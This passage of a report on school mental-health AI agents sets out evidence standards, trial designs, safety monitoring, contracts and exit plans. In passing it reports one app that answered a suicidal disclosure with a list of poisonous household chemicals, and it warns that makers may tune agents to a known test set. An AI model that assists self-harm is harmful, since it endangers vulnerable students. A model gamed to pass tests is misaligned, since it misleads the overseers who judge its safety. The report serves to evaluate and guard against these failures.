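The case for monitored use depends on a school agent replacing riskier conversations with ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have measured whether it would, and survey figures suggest that much of the use would be new. McBain and colleagues found that about 8 per cent of young people asked a chatbot for mental health advice at least monthly. In a school of 1,000 students, that would be 80. If 300 students used the school's agent regularly, at least 220 would be new to regular use, even if all 80 switched. Some of the 80 would not switch, because a student who wants to hide suicidal thoughts from the school has a good reason to stay with ChatGPT.

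The effect on counsellors' time is also uncertain. Boulware told KQED that students would otherwise spend the hours they use Alongside waiting outside a counsellor's office, which frees the district's six social-emotional counsellors for crises. But a chat saves no staff time if the student would never have visited a counsellor.

Alerts, meanwhile, create work for counsellors. Suppose Alongside flags 2 per cent of Corsicana's 6,000 students in a year, and half of those 120 alerts correctly identify a student in danger. If each alert takes 45 minutes to check and each student in danger needs five hours of meetings, the six counsellors would spend 90 hours on checks and 300 on meetings, or 65 hours each. The app would have to spare them 780 half-hour visits to offset that time. The 390 hours spent on alerts may be the most useful of the counsellors' year, but a seller can't easily promise both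 to find many more students in danger and to reduce the counsellors' workload.

The American School Counselor Association's *ASCA Position Statements* include none devoted to AI chatbots, but the statement on digital technology covers software that monitors students for harmful behaviour. It asks counsellors to press for policies that send concerns directly to parents, along with referrals and a procedure for emergencies when the counsellor is unavailable. Applying such policies to support agents would share some of the work with families, though a school would need an exception for students who are afraid of their parents.

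An agent could also weaken the case for hiring staff. The American Psychological Association warns that AI must not become an excuse to invest less in the human workforce, and the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry wants rules to stop automated systems from reducing needed care. Neither organization shows that districts with agents hire fewer counsellors, but the temptation is obvious when a subscription costs much less than a salary. A district could guard against it by committing to keep its counselling posts when it buys the agent, since it will need those counsellors to answer the agent's alerts.

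### What waiting costs

According to Hopelab, 18 per cent of American adolescents aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the past year, and 40 per cent of those received no mental health care. At those rates, a school of 1,000 students would have 180 with depression, 72 of them without care. If an agent would help 10 of those 72 each year to recover when they would otherwise have stayed ill, a three-year delay would leave 30 students ill for longer than necessary. If the agent doesn't work, the delay does those students no harm and saves the school three years of subscription fees.

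Students lose less by waiting if the school meanwhile offers something with better evidence, such as guided online CBT for those with anxiety disorders. A trial can also give half its participants the agent immediately. A 12-week trial with a three-month follow-up fits within a school year, although finding schools, getting consent and analysing the results could extend the work to two years. Regulatory clearance would add time. By then the developer may have replaced the model, in which case the safety tests would need repeating even if the evidence of benefit still applied.

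The bigger danger is that nobody pays for the trial and the wait for evidence never ends. One district that refuses to buy untested agents will hardly change a maker's plans, but a group of districts might if it also offers to take part in a trial.

Schools do not always hold human-led programmes to the same standard of proof. An Associated Press analysis cited by the UCLA Center for Mental Health in Schools found that at least 16 of the 20 largest US districts offered students online therapy in 2024, under contracts worth more than $70 million. A professor the centre consulted said that principals often have little ability to judge the quality of such services, and that online services probably get even less scrutiny.

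Some of this double standard is reasonable. Licensed therapists can lose their licence, and the same professor noted research suggesting that online therapy can work as well as in-person therapy. A therapist's bad habit affects only that therapist's clients, while a fault in a model can recur in every school that uses it. That justifies extra safety tests for agents, but not asking for less proof of benefit from a human-led programme that makes the same promise.

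### An illustration per 1,000 students

Suppose a school offers an agent to 1,000 students for a year and 300 use it. Because of the agent, some of them improve noticeably, and a few may come to serious harm, such as a suicide attempt or a long delay in treating an eating disorder. If the school judges that one serious harm outweighs 20 improvements, then:

net benefit = improvements − 20 × serious harms

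We assume that, among the 300 student users, between 10 and 30 improve and between zero and 2.7 serious harms occur. The upper figure for harms is 0.9 per cent of 300, a rate that the Kai trial in adults could not rule out.

| Students who improve (assumed) | Net benefit with no serious harms | Net benefit with 1 | Net benefit with 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −10 | −44 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | −34 |
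| 30 | 30 | 10 | −24 |

The uncertainty about benefit changes the result by 20 points, and the uncertainty about harm changes it by 54. A trial that measured only symptom relief might therefore not settle the decision. The weight of 20 given to harm is a value judgement, and a parent might reasonably choose 100, which would make the result depend even more on the rate of harm.

A serious harm the agent prevents gets the same weight as one it causes. If its alerts prevented one more serious harm than its replies caused, the agent would be worth having even if nobody's symptoms improved. This is the best argument for monitored use, but it depends on how many students in danger the agent finds and whether they then get help sooner, and sellers have shown neither. If human review by coaches prevented two-thirds of the harms, the worst case with 20 improvements would rise from −34 to 2.

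If 20 students improve, the break-even rate is one serious harm per 300 users. By the rule of three, if 900 users had no such harm, a school could be fairly confident that the true rate was below that. If only 5 students improved, the break-even rate would be one in 1,200, and the school would need 3,600 users without a serious harm. A product that helps only a little therefore needs more evidence of safety, although sellers of modest wellness tools often present less. These numbers are valid only if reviewers can tell which harms the agent caused.

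### Proof in proportion to risk

The burden of proof should be higher when students are younger, when they are at higher risk, and when the agent acts without a human, because each of these increases the possible harm. Christian Espinosa, who runs a medical device cybersecurity consultancy, told TechInformed that evidence should scale with intended use and risk, much as the American Psychological Association recommends.

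A maker's claim should be able to raise the burden of proof but not lower it. A maker that claims its agent treats depression is promising more, and the claim may lead a student to put off other care. A modest claim doesn't make the agent's replies safer. Espinosa warned that a "not medical advice" disclaimer "will not save you" if the product behaves as though it were making clinical judgements. An agent that asks students about suicide therefore needs proof that it does this well, even if its maker calls it everyday support.

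A reasonable scale might look like this.

| Product and students | Proof before use |
|---|---|
| AI that drafts materials for staff | Staff check every draft |
| Service in which a person sends every message | Tests of whether coaches catch bad suggestions; a trial if the seller claims a benefit |
| Agent for students aged 16 and over with mild problems, with staff on call | A randomised trial of a similar agent in young adults; safety tests of the current version; close monitoring |
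| Agent for younger students, or for every student | A randomised trial in the same age group; safety tests of the current version; close monitoring |
| Agent that claims to treat an illness, or is meant for students at high risk | A randomised trial in such students; safety tests of the current version; close monitoring; regulatory clearance |

The age limit of 16 is a judgement, and a district could defend 15 or 17. Giving an agent to every student requires strong proof because any large group includes some students at high risk, whom the school may not have identified. A graded scale is also easier to evade than a flat ban, because a seller could test an agent with older students with mild problems and a school could then give it to everyone. The required proof should therefore depend on which students actually get access.

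No sizeable randomised trial of an LLM agent has enrolled under-18s. By this standard, a school could offer a well-tested agent to some older students under close monitoring, but a 12-year-old should get one only as part of a trial. Schools give Alongside to students from fourth grade up, but it does not yet have the evidence that such use requires.

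## A trial and monitoring programme for an agent used by minors

A maker can gather this evidence in stages, starting with simulated students and giving the agent to more real students only after it passes the previous stage. Published advice supports several of the requirements in the table. The order of the stages and all the numbers except the 15-minute response are proposals, and an ethics committee might reasonably choose stricter ones.

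| Stage | Students | Condition for moving on | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tests by outsiders | None | The agent catches at least 270 of 300 scripted disclosures and never assists self-harm; a person responds within 15 minutes, day or night | Common Sense Media for the response time and tested procedures; the counts are a proposal |
| Supervised study | 100, aged 16 and 17, for 8 weeks | Staff answer every alert on time; 80% of students complete the last questionnaire; no serious harm traced to the agent | Proposal |
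| Randomised trial | About 2,200 in the age group to be served | Clear benefit at six months; a 5-point rise in the share who deteriorate ruled out | FDA committee for large, independent trials in each age group; the pass marks are a proposal |
| Limited release | 3,000 for a school year | No serious harm traced to the agent; staff answer 95% of alerts within 15 minutes | Proposal |
| Wider use | Schools serving the tested age group | Continued monitoring, with power to suspend the agent | FDA committee for monitoring; the power to suspend is a proposal |

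### Outside tests before any student logs in

The testers should choose the conversations, keep them secret from the maker and test the exact version of the agent that students will use. With 300 scripted disclosures, a measured sensitivity of 90 per cent is accurate to within about 4 percentage points. At least half of the disclosures should be indirect.

Testers also need to repeat each conversation because the model's replies vary. If a model gives a harmful reply to a particular message one time in ten, a single run will miss it 90 per cent of the time. Thirty runs have a 96 per cent chance of revealing it.

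Some replies should fail the agent, whatever its average score. In Common Sense Media's tests, one consumer app answered a disclosure of suicidal thoughts with a list of poisonous household chemicals. Testers should also check for less dramatic failures. Wysa's consumer app had a tester write a safety plan but could not retrieve it later the same day. Testers should check phone numbers too, because an agent may still recommend a well-known American eating disorder helpline that has permanently closed.

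A school should ask for separate results in each language its students write in. The Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* (2025) describes Clairity, an app that analysed students' counselling sessions for signs of suicide risk. Its makers had trained it on the language of a mostly white population, so some researchers doubted its accuracy for other young people.

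### A small study with older teenagers

The supervised study is meant to find practical problems, so nobody should expect it to show benefit. *Youth Aware of Mental Health for Danish School Adolescents* describes a similar early study of a classroom programme. Its researchers planned to recruit students aged 14 to 16 in 8 to 10 schools and measure how many took part, how many answered the questionnaires and how closely staff followed the manual.

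In the agent's version of this study, clinicians would read every conversation the same day. If 100 students wrote as much as Therabot's users, they would send 26,000 messages in eight weeks, or about 460 a day. One or two clinicians could read these along with the agent's replies. The clinicians would also interview the students, because 17-year-olds can usually explain what annoyed or upset them.

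If none of the 100 students came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. The results would also provide little evidence about younger students. A trial with 12-year-olds should therefore start with 100 of them, with the same daily reading, before admitting the rest.

### Why whole schools enter the trial together

Researchers could assign individual students to the agent or a comparator. *Effectiveness of the school‐based internet intervention StresSOS* reports a German trial that recruited students through their schools and assigned them individually to an online programme or a comparator. But friends share advice, and a student in the comparison group might borrow a classmate's login.

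Such leaks alone are a fairly weak reason to randomise whole schools. If a share c of the comparison group used the agent and got its full benefit, the difference between the groups would be multiplied by 1 − c, and the trial would need 1 / (1 − c)² times as many students. A leak of 20 per cent would require 1.56 times as many, a smaller increase than randomising schools requires in the calculation that follows.

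The stronger reason to randomise whole schools is that all students in a school share its staff. Once the agent starts sending alerts, counsellors may have less time for students who don't use it, or may become better at noticing when any student is in trouble. In either case, comparison students at the same school no longer get its usual support. Randomising whole schools avoids this because staff at the comparison schools don't receive the agent's alerts.

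This makes the trial larger because students at the same school resemble each other. Parker, Nunns and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials*, give the standard correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of students per school who provide results. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in scores that lies between schools rather than between students in the same school. If ρ were zero, scores from students in the same school would be no more alike than scores from students in different schools.

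A trial that randomises individual students needs 392 per group to detect an effect of 0.2. If it randomises schools instead, with 50 students per school and an intraclass correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so each group needs about 776 students. Allowing for 30 per cent dropout raises this to about 1,110 (776 / 0.7) in 23 schools per group, or 46 schools in all.

This estimate is slightly cautious. If 30 per cent of students drop out, only 35 per school provide results, and the design effect falls to 1.68. Nineteen schools per group would then be enough, leaving four to spare in case schools withdraw. The table shows how the number of schools changes with the intraclass correlation, again assuming 35 students per school complete the trial.

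| Intraclass correlation | Where it comes from | Design effect | Schools per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | Median for students' own answers | 1.54 | 18 |
| 0.02 | Assumption in the calculation | 1.68 | 19 |
| 0.028 | Median in a review of UK school health trials | 1.95 | 22 |
| 0.04 | Practical upper limit for students' own answers | 2.36 | 27 |
| 0.092 | Median for teachers' ratings | 4.13 | 47 |

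Most of these values come from Parker and colleagues, who reanalysed five British school trials. Teachers' ratings have a much higher correlation because one teacher often rates a whole class and may be generally strict or lenient. A trial that used them as its main outcome would need more than twice as many schools. Correlations also tended to be higher in MYRIAD, the mindfulness trial, which recruited schools across the UK. A trial covering several American states should therefore plan for closer to 30 schools per group than 23.

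However many students take part at each school, the trial needs at least 392 × ρ schools per group, which is about eight when the within-school correlation ρ is 0.02. A typical district is therefore too small to run the trial alone.

The calculation also assumes that the agent improves the average score of everyone enrolled by 0.2 standard deviations. If researchers enrolled entire year groups and only 40 per cent of students used the agent, an effect of 0.2 among users would shrink to 0.08 overall. The trial would then need about 2,450 students per group before the correction for schools. It is more practical to enrol students who have at least mild symptoms and want to try such a product, and to monitor safety among everyone who can log in.

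### Keeping schools in the trial

Schools, as well as individual students, can drop out of a trial. Parker, Nunns and colleagues reviewed 64 British trials in *Characteristics and practices of school-based cluster randomised controlled trials* (2021) and found that half had lost at least one school, class or year group. Only four had a sample size calculation that allowed for this.

*Efficacy of a school-based, universal prevention programme for depression and anxiety* (Grummitt, O'Dean and colleagues, 2025) reports an Australian trial that was weakened when schools withdrew. The trial tested six online lessons based on CBT with students whose average age was 13.8. The researchers approached 976 schools and recruited 17. Seven withdrew before the first questionnaires, six of them after learning that they would be in the comparison group. The remaining ten schools were too few to reliably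 detect the effect the researchers were looking for. Students who took the lessons had slightly less anxiety after three months, but the two groups of schools may have differed from the start because of the withdrawals.

MYRIAD lost only one of its 85 schools soon after randomisation. Its researchers recruited pupils and collected their first answers before telling any school its group, according to Jones and colleagues. That order also prevents the bias that arises when more students sign up at schools that know they will get the new product. An agent trial should do the same, and promise comparison schools free access afterwards if the agent passes.

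### Comparator and outcomes

All schools in the trial would keep their usual counselling. Students in the comparison schools would also get a journaling app or fixed self-help programme that takes about as much time as the agent. A third group with usual counselling alone would show how much either product adds, but would bring the total to 69 schools. That is ambitious but possible, since *Study protocol of the e-Intervention Enhancing Mental Health in Adolescents (IMPROVA) project* describes a planned trial with 64 schools and 6,000 students in four countries. If there is only enough money for two groups, the journaling comparison is more useful, because a school could buy notebooks instead of the agent.

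Before the first student enrols, the researchers should publish a plan that states one main outcome, when they will measure it and how they will analyse the results. A sensible choice is the Revised Child Anxiety and Depression Scale, which researchers have used in British schools with pupils aged 9 to 16. The main measurement should come at six months or later, with another at a year. The IMPROVA researchers take their main measurement on the day the programme ends and another six months later.

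Late measurements can also reveal harm. In a trial of an earlier version of the Australian lessons, students' depression and anxiety symptoms rose at six and 12 months and later returned to the level of the comparison group. A trial that stopped after eight weeks could have missed the rise.

The other outcomes should cover daily functioning, such as sleep, friendships, schoolwork and attendance. Researchers should also record visits to a counsellor or doctor, since the fall in Kai users' intention to seek therapy doesn't show whether they sought it.

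### Measuring harm and stopping early

To measure harm, researchers can start with the events that Taher and colleagues' specialist panel agreed to count as serious, including suicide attempts and increased self-harm. They should add dependence, compulsive reassurance-seeking and delusional beliefs, and ask both groups the same questions. Grummitt's team removed the question about suicidal thoughts from its depression scale for ethical reasons. Without that question, researchers don't have to respond to alarming answers, but they also can't tell whether suicidal thoughts became more common. An agent trial should keep the question and have clinicians ready to contact students the same day.

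If 8 per cent of students deteriorated in each group, a trial of this size could rule out excess deterioration of more than about 4 percentage points. It would still be far too small to measure rare harms such as suicide attempts.

An independent safety board would see the results during the trial and could stop it. In the StresSOS trial, researchers consulted their board once a year, which is too slow for an agent that can send thousands of messages in a day. The following rules are a proposal.

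- The board meets after the first 100 students have used the agent for two weeks, and then monthly.
- The researchers report any suicide attempt or hospital admission for mental illness to the board within 24 hours, from either group.
- They switch the agent off at once if it gives instructions for self-harm or tells a student to hide danger from adults. It stays off until outsiders have tested a correction.
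- They pause enrolment if staff fail to answer two alerts within an hour.
- The board considers stopping the whole trial if deterioration is clearly more common in the agent group.

"Clearly" needs a definition in advance. If the board checks for a difference five times and uses the usual 5 per cent threshold each time, it has about a 14 per cent chance of a false alarm when the agent is harmless. A stricter threshold at the early meetings keeps the overall chance of a false alarm near 5 per cent. The board could accept weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than for declaring success early, since wrongly stopping the trial and wrongly declaring success have very different consequences for students.

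### Consent, assent and results by group

Parents consent to a minor's participation, and the minor gives assent, meaning their own agreement. Trials have handled parental consent differently. Of the 64 British trials, 29 included parents or pupils unless they opted out. In MYRIAD, parents could opt out, and researchers then asked the pupils themselves. In Grummitt's trial, government schools had to get parents' active consent, while independent schools could assume consent unless a parent objected.

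Active consent is the better choice for a product that stores a child's private conversations. But it excludes children whose parents never return the form, and these may be the children with the least support. Researchers should report how many students they lose this way, and ask the ethics committee whether older teenagers who are afraid of a parent can consent for themselves.

A student can't give meaningful assent without knowing who will read the chats. Alongside handles part of this well. Common Sense Media found that after an alert, the agent told the student that the counsellor would see their answers to the safety questions but not the earlier chat, and asked whether they wanted to add a message. The trial's clinicians would read more than that, and the assent form has to tell students this. Students should be able to leave the trial at any time without giving a reason.

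The researchers should report benefits, harms and missed alerts separately by age band, language and disability, although these results will be imprecise. With about 35 students per school completing the trial, it can reliably detect effects of about 0.27 or more in an age band containing a third of them. For speakers of a particular language who make up 5 per cent of the sample, the smallest reliably detectable effect is about 0.63, so a result of "no significant difference" would give them little reassurance. Researchers can deliberately recruit more of these students, and school districts can combine results from several trials.

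### Reporting the trial

CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for reporting trials involving AI, asks researchers to state which version of the software they tested, how people interacted with it and what errors it made. A companion guideline, SPIRIT-AI, covers trial plans. CHART, published in 2025, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice and asks for details of the model and prompts. CHART suits the simulated tests better than the trial.

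These details are often missing. Cho's *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* reviewed 20 studies published up to May 2025 and called for more open reporting of models and prompts. None of the 20 reported a registered randomised trial. Trials of whole schools also leave out details. Only 18 of 33 British trials published after a 2012 guideline gave the intraclass correlation it asks for, and without that number later teams have to guess how many schools they need.

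### When the model, prompt or filter changes

The maker should keep the same version throughout the trial, except for urgent safety corrections, and record the date of each correction. Changes after release are unavoidable. The rules in the table are a proposal, and a maker under FDA review could adapt them for a predetermined change control plan.

| Change | What the maker does first |
|---|---|
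| New helpline number or corrected wording | Regression test of the affected conversations |
| Revised instructions to the model, or a new setting for the safety filter | Full regression test, including ordinary messages |
| New underlying model, memory between chats, or another language | Full outside tests and a bridging study |
| Younger students, a claim to treat illness, a different therapy, or less human review | New trial |

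A regression test repeats a fixed set of conversations to check that a change has not broken anything. Suppose the old version caught 270 of 300 disclosures and the new one caught 262, missing 20 that the old one caught and catching 12 that the old one missed. The net loss of eight could easily be chance, but a clinician should still read the 20 newly missed cases because they may have something in common, such as eating disorders. Outsiders should keep some of the conversations secret and replace them each year, or the maker will gradually tune the agent to the test.

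In a bridging study, researchers compare the old and new versions in real use to judge whether the earlier trial still applies. They can randomise individual students here because all of them share the same staff and alert system. Suppose the old version sends one reply that needs correcting for every 2,000 messages, as Therabot did. To detect a doubling of that rate, reviewers would need about 47,000 messages for each version. Around 210 students per group would produce that many in 12 weeks if they wrote as often as the Kai users. The study would need somewhat more students if most of the bad replies went to a few of them.

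A study of that size could miss a modest loss of benefit, and small losses could add up over successive versions. The maker should therefore compare each new version with the one tested in the original trial, if it still runs, as well as with the version it replaces. If the company behind the underlying model has retired that model, the maker can compare the new version's results with the trial's records instead. A new randomised trial every five years or so would be a sensible way to catch losses that these comparisons miss.

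### Monitoring after release

During the limited release, 3,000 students would use the agent for a school year. If it seriously harmed none of them, the true rate of serious harm would probably be below 1 in 1,000. If it did seriously harm a student, independent reviewers would look for the cause, and the count would restart once the problem was fixed. The FDA committee advised that monitoring after release should mirror the evidence collected before it, so schools should keep using the trial's questionnaires and definitions of harm.

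Someone also has to collect reports of harm. Britain's medicines regulator runs the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients, carers and professionals can report problems with medicines and medical devices. However, 15 of the 18 specialists on Taher and colleagues' panel agreed that they had not known it covered digital therapy. Products sold as wellness support also generally fall outside such systems.

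Districts could instead require a shared incident register in their contracts. Taher's panel wanted each report to state how severe the problem was, how long it lasted and whether the person stopped using the product, and to include the person's own account of what happened. A school register should add the agent's version and the student's age band. Makers would report serious incidents to the district within 24 hours and warn their other customers within three days. The panel also suggested collecting symptom scores inside the product, which would catch some problems that nobody reports.

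Finding missed crises takes more work, because reviewers have to read chats the agent did not flag. Suppose they read a random 2,000 of a district's 100,000 unflagged chats and find two that should have set off an alert. The best estimate is 100 missed crises, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 360. Reviewers will learn more if they also read the chats that a second, more sensitive screening program rates as most worrying, and chats from students who gave alarming questionnaire answers. After any suicide attempt, a clinician should look back through the student's chats for warning signs the agent missed. The school needs to tell students and parents about these reviews in advance.

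Alerts need regular drills. Twice a month, the district can send a simulated disclosure without warning staff, sometimes at 3 a.m. or during the summer, and time the response. Even if all 24 drills in a year succeeded, the true rate of late responses could still be as high as about one in eight, so districts should pool their results. The drills should test the substitute on each shift as well as the person on call. Common Sense Media also recommends that the agent give serious disclosures a suitable risk label, which only a human can lower.

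### Contracts and exit plans

A school can secure most of this through the contract. Common Sense Media advises schools to request documents showing what triggers an alert, how fast staff respond, and how they hand a student over to local services, along with evidence that these procedures have been tested. Some American states require school staff to tell parents if a student discloses their sexual or gender identity. Schools in those states should decide how the agent will handle such a conversation before one takes place.

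Other terms are proposals. The maker should give 30 days' notice of any major change, allow independent auditors to read chats, report its error counts and let the school publish bad results. The school should be able to suspend the agent immediately without paying a penalty.

It should also expect the product to disappear one day. In April 2026, two of the five apps Common Sense Media was testing vanished from app stores. Earkick left Apple's store during the tests. Youper left both Apple's and Google's late in the month, shortly after the testers sent preliminary findings to all five companies. The two companies gave no public explanation, so the timing doesn't prove that the findings were the reason. Together the companies had reported more than 3 million users, who got no warning or referral to other help.

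Earkick promises in its App Store listing that users don't have to register and that everything stays on their device or in their own cloud storage. That protects privacy, but it may also have left the company with no way to contact users once the app was gone. A school can avoid the problem by keeping its own list of students who use the agent.

Schools have lost products too. Clarigent Health, the company behind the Clairity app, vacated its office and took down its website in early 2025, two months after a Cincinnati Enquirer investigation. More than 80 schools in the area had used the app. The newspaper obtained records from 65 school districts and found no data from any school showing that the app had helped prevent suicide.

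A company may also have a good reason to close quickly. Joe Braidwood closed his start-up, Yara AI, after deciding that its product was too dangerous (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*). A school therefore needs an exit plan that works within hours, as well as one for an orderly closure.

In a planned shutdown, the maker would give 90 days' notice and keep the alerts running until the last chat. Students would be able to save their safety plans, and counsellors would meet those who had used the agent most, since losing it may feel like losing a friend. The maker would then delete the data, except for records required by law or for an investigation. In an emergency, the school would switch off the agent and, the same day, give students the name of a person they can talk to. A bankrupt company can't be relied on to keep its promises, so the school has to keep its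 own copies of safety plans, open alerts and contact details.

### A checklist for schools

A school can ask the seller and itself these questions. If the answer to any of the first seven is no, minors should not use the agent outside a supervised study or trial.

- Has a randomised trial tested the agent in the age group that will use it, or, for students aged 16 and over with mild problems, a similar agent in young adults?
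- Did the trial have a registered plan, an active comparator and results at six months or later?
- Did researchers ask both groups about harm, and does the report account for everyone who dropped out?
- Have outsiders tested the version on sale now, in the languages our students use?
- Do we know what share of simulated disclosures it misses, including indirect ones and those about eating disorders?
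- Can two named people respond to alerts at every hour of the year, and have we tested this at night and during a holiday?
- Do parents and students know who can read the chats, and have both agreed?
- Do we have enough counsellors to help the students whom the agent identifies?
- What does the agent do if a student is afraid of a parent?
- Which changes must the maker tell us about, and what tests will it run first?
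- Who reads a sample of the unflagged chats, and how often?
- Where do we report an incident, and will the maker tell us about incidents at other schools?
- Who in the school can switch the agent off today?
- If the company closed tonight, whom would our students talk to tomorrow?
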